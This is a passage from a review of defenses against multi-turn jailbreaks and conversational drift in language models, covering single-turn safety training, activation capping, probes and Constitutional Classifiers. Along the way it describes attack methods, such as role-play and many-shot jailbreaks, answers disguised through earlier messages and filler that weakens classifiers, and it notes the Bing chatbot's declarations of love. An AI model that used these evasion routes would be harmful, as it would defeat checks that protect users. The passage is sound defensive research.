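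Defending against multi-turn attacks may not require training on conversations. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five open models only on single harmful requests, each paired with a good and a bad reply. Seven multi-turn attacks then succeeded 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for earlier training methods. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points, although those tests don't measure whether models refuse harmless requests. The result suggests that some of the weakness in conversations is already present on the first turn.

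The researchers also derived a condition for when this transfer should work:

risk ≤ [1 − *ρ*(1 − *e*^(2*ε*−Δ))] × *B* + *L*

Here *B* is the original model's risk over a conversation, and *ρ* is the share of that risk in situations that match a training example. Δ is how much training suppressed unsafe words in those examples, on a log scale, and *L* is any new risk elsewhere. *ε* limits how much the risk can differ between a conversation and the matching single request. If *ρ* is 0.8, Δ is 3 and *L* is zero, the bound is 31% of *B* when *ε* is 0.5, but no lower than *B* when *ε* is 1.5.

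If conversation history greatly changes how a model responds to the same harmful intent, single-turn training loses its guarantee. Even when the effect is small, the bound doesn't guarantee that the trained model will improve on the original in actual use. It calculates *B* over the trained model's conversations, which may differ from those the original model would have had.

### Training a model to ignore its mistakes

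Nam and colleagues used training to address a different problem, in which a model repeats errors already in its context. They inserted wrong answers into the training prompts, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier replies, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They compared three small models trained this way with models given the same kind of training without the inserted errors.

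When the user suggested a wrong answer, average accuracy was about 52% with the new training and 33% with ordinary training, a relative gain of 60%. When the wrong answers appeared as the model's own replies, the relative gain was 43%. The benefit was uneven, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the logic and knowledge tests.

Models trained to ignore inserted errors did not consistently improve when they had to correct real ones over several attempts at a problem in a live conversation. Nam and colleagues explain that their training protects an ability the model already has. If a model can't solve a problem in a fresh session, ignoring its failed attempts won't be enough for it to succeed.

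*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces roughly 70% to 90% of errors in its multi-turn tests to earlier replies. Its remedy is to train the model by judging its answer at the end of a conversation against the answer it gives when all the instructions arrive in a single message.

### Limiting the internal state

If a conversation has moved the model's activations into an unusual region, a developer could push them back without changing the transcript or the weights. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for how far the activations extend toward the assistant end of their Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation *h* with

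*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the minimum. If *h*·*v* is above *τ*, nothing changes. If *h*·*v* is 2 and *τ* is 5, the software adds 3 units of *v* and brings the value up to exactly 5. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same amount every time, even when the model is behaving normally.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, setting its minimum near the average for normal assistant replies. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. Without the cap, the jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still work after a cut of that size. The researchers chose the settings partly by their results on these same tests, so the reduction may be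 somewhat smaller on new ones.

The evidence from long conversations is more limited. The capped models gave safer replies in a handful of replayed conversations, including some with simulated users in emotional distress, but Lu and colleagues report no failure rates for such conversations. Capping works on the current activations, whether one message or fifty moved them, so it doesn't require an accumulated state.

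The side effects of capping may depend on the user's language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen3-32B's normal state lies in 31 languages. English was the only language in which it was above the minimum calibrated on English text. A cap with that minimum would therefore act on ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online. They did not run the cap, so its effect on the replies is unknown. Capping could also spoil an interactive story in which the user wants a convincing villain.

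Some internal interventions work less well. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop many-shot jailbreaks by steering models with several vectors meant to distinguish the user's words from the assistant's. Each vector was either too weak to help or so strong that it disrupted normal learning from context.

### Monitoring the internal state

A developer can also monitor the activations without changing them. The obvious signal is the refusal direction, which was weak during successful jailbreaks in the STAR study. But it can also be weak in long, harmless conversations, so Li and colleagues warn against relying on a single threshold, which would either interrupt ordinary users or miss attacks. They suggest flagging a conversation only when the refusal signal keeps falling and the replies also become more closely tied to a role set up at the start. They also propose watching for professional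 roles combined with softened requests in the first turn or two, though a nurse with a genuine question might open a conversation in much the same way as an attacker.

A probe avoids some of this difficulty because it learns from labeled examples how harmful exchanges appear in the model's activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a simple probe that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It reads activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

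The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and if training treated every token as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight during training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

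They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of messages in a collection of real user chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. That is impressive for such a simple method, but the result applies to a narrow set of topics and to exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens.

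### Judging the whole conversation

A harmful conversation may contain no single message that looks harmful. Anthropic's first system used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the output classifier received the reply without the rest of the conversation, so attackers could have the model disguise its answer in terms that only made sense with the earlier messages.

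The 2026 version reads each part of the reply together with everything before it. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the older design by paying people to break both. They counted a vulnerability as serious if a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real requests refused |
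|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply in context | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves compute by checking all traffic with a probe and sending only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. It then blocks or allows those replies based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

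The evidence for better protection is less certain than the table suggests. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The time needed to find a vulnerability also suggests better protection. Four attacks got past the older design on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against the single classifier that read replies in context, and it took 100 hours. None did so against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the paid program eventually defeated the two-classifier system in the third row.

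Most of the drop in refusal rate between the first and final systems must come from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first one, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. False refusals also add up over a long conversation. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked by mistake, a user who sent 50 requests would have about a 2.5% chance of having at least one blocked by mistake.

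These classifiers screen only for information about weapons and would not have flagged the Bing chatbot's declarations of love. A company could train others to detect romantic attachment, encouragement of delusions or sudden hostility, but harmful cases of these are harder to distinguish from normal conversation. Very long conversations could also weaken detection, as neutral filler did in Chen and colleagues' tests of other safety classifiers.

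### Matching defenses to explanations

| Explanation | Defense it favors | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns are evidence for a persona | Delete those turns, or add contrary evidence | Deleting them helps no more than deleting the same amount of neutral text |
| Recent material primes the reply, as in people | Put neutral text between that material and the next request | The effect is just as strong after a long gap, as with repeated words in Ren and Wang's base models |
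| The model starts too close to switching | More safety training | Training prevents failures in fresh conversations but not after long ones |
| The model copies its own mistakes | Delete its replies, or train it with inserted errors | Failures are as common after correct replies as after wrong ones |
| Early instructions lose attention | Repeat them near the latest message | Repeating them raises attention to them, but failures continue |
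| The internal state has moved | Probes and activation capping | Capping returns activations to their normal range, but failures continue |
| More turns give more chances to fail | Check every reply | The same message fails more often after a long history than after a short one |

Checking every reply is the defense that depends least on which explanation is right. A classifier can block a harmful answer whether it came from a persona, a copied mistake or chance, if the classifier can detect that kind of harm. But blocking answers doesn't make the model more stable, so the classifier may keep blocking replies in the same conversation.

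Starting a fresh session works under every explanation in which the earlier text matters, because it removes that text. It doesn't help if long conversations go wrong only because each message is another chance for failure, since fifty messages then carry the same total risk in one conversation as in ten conversations of five. Even then, it doesn't add risk, and the user loses only the convenience of the old context. Unlike a classifier, a fresh session can also stop behavior that nobody thought to look for.
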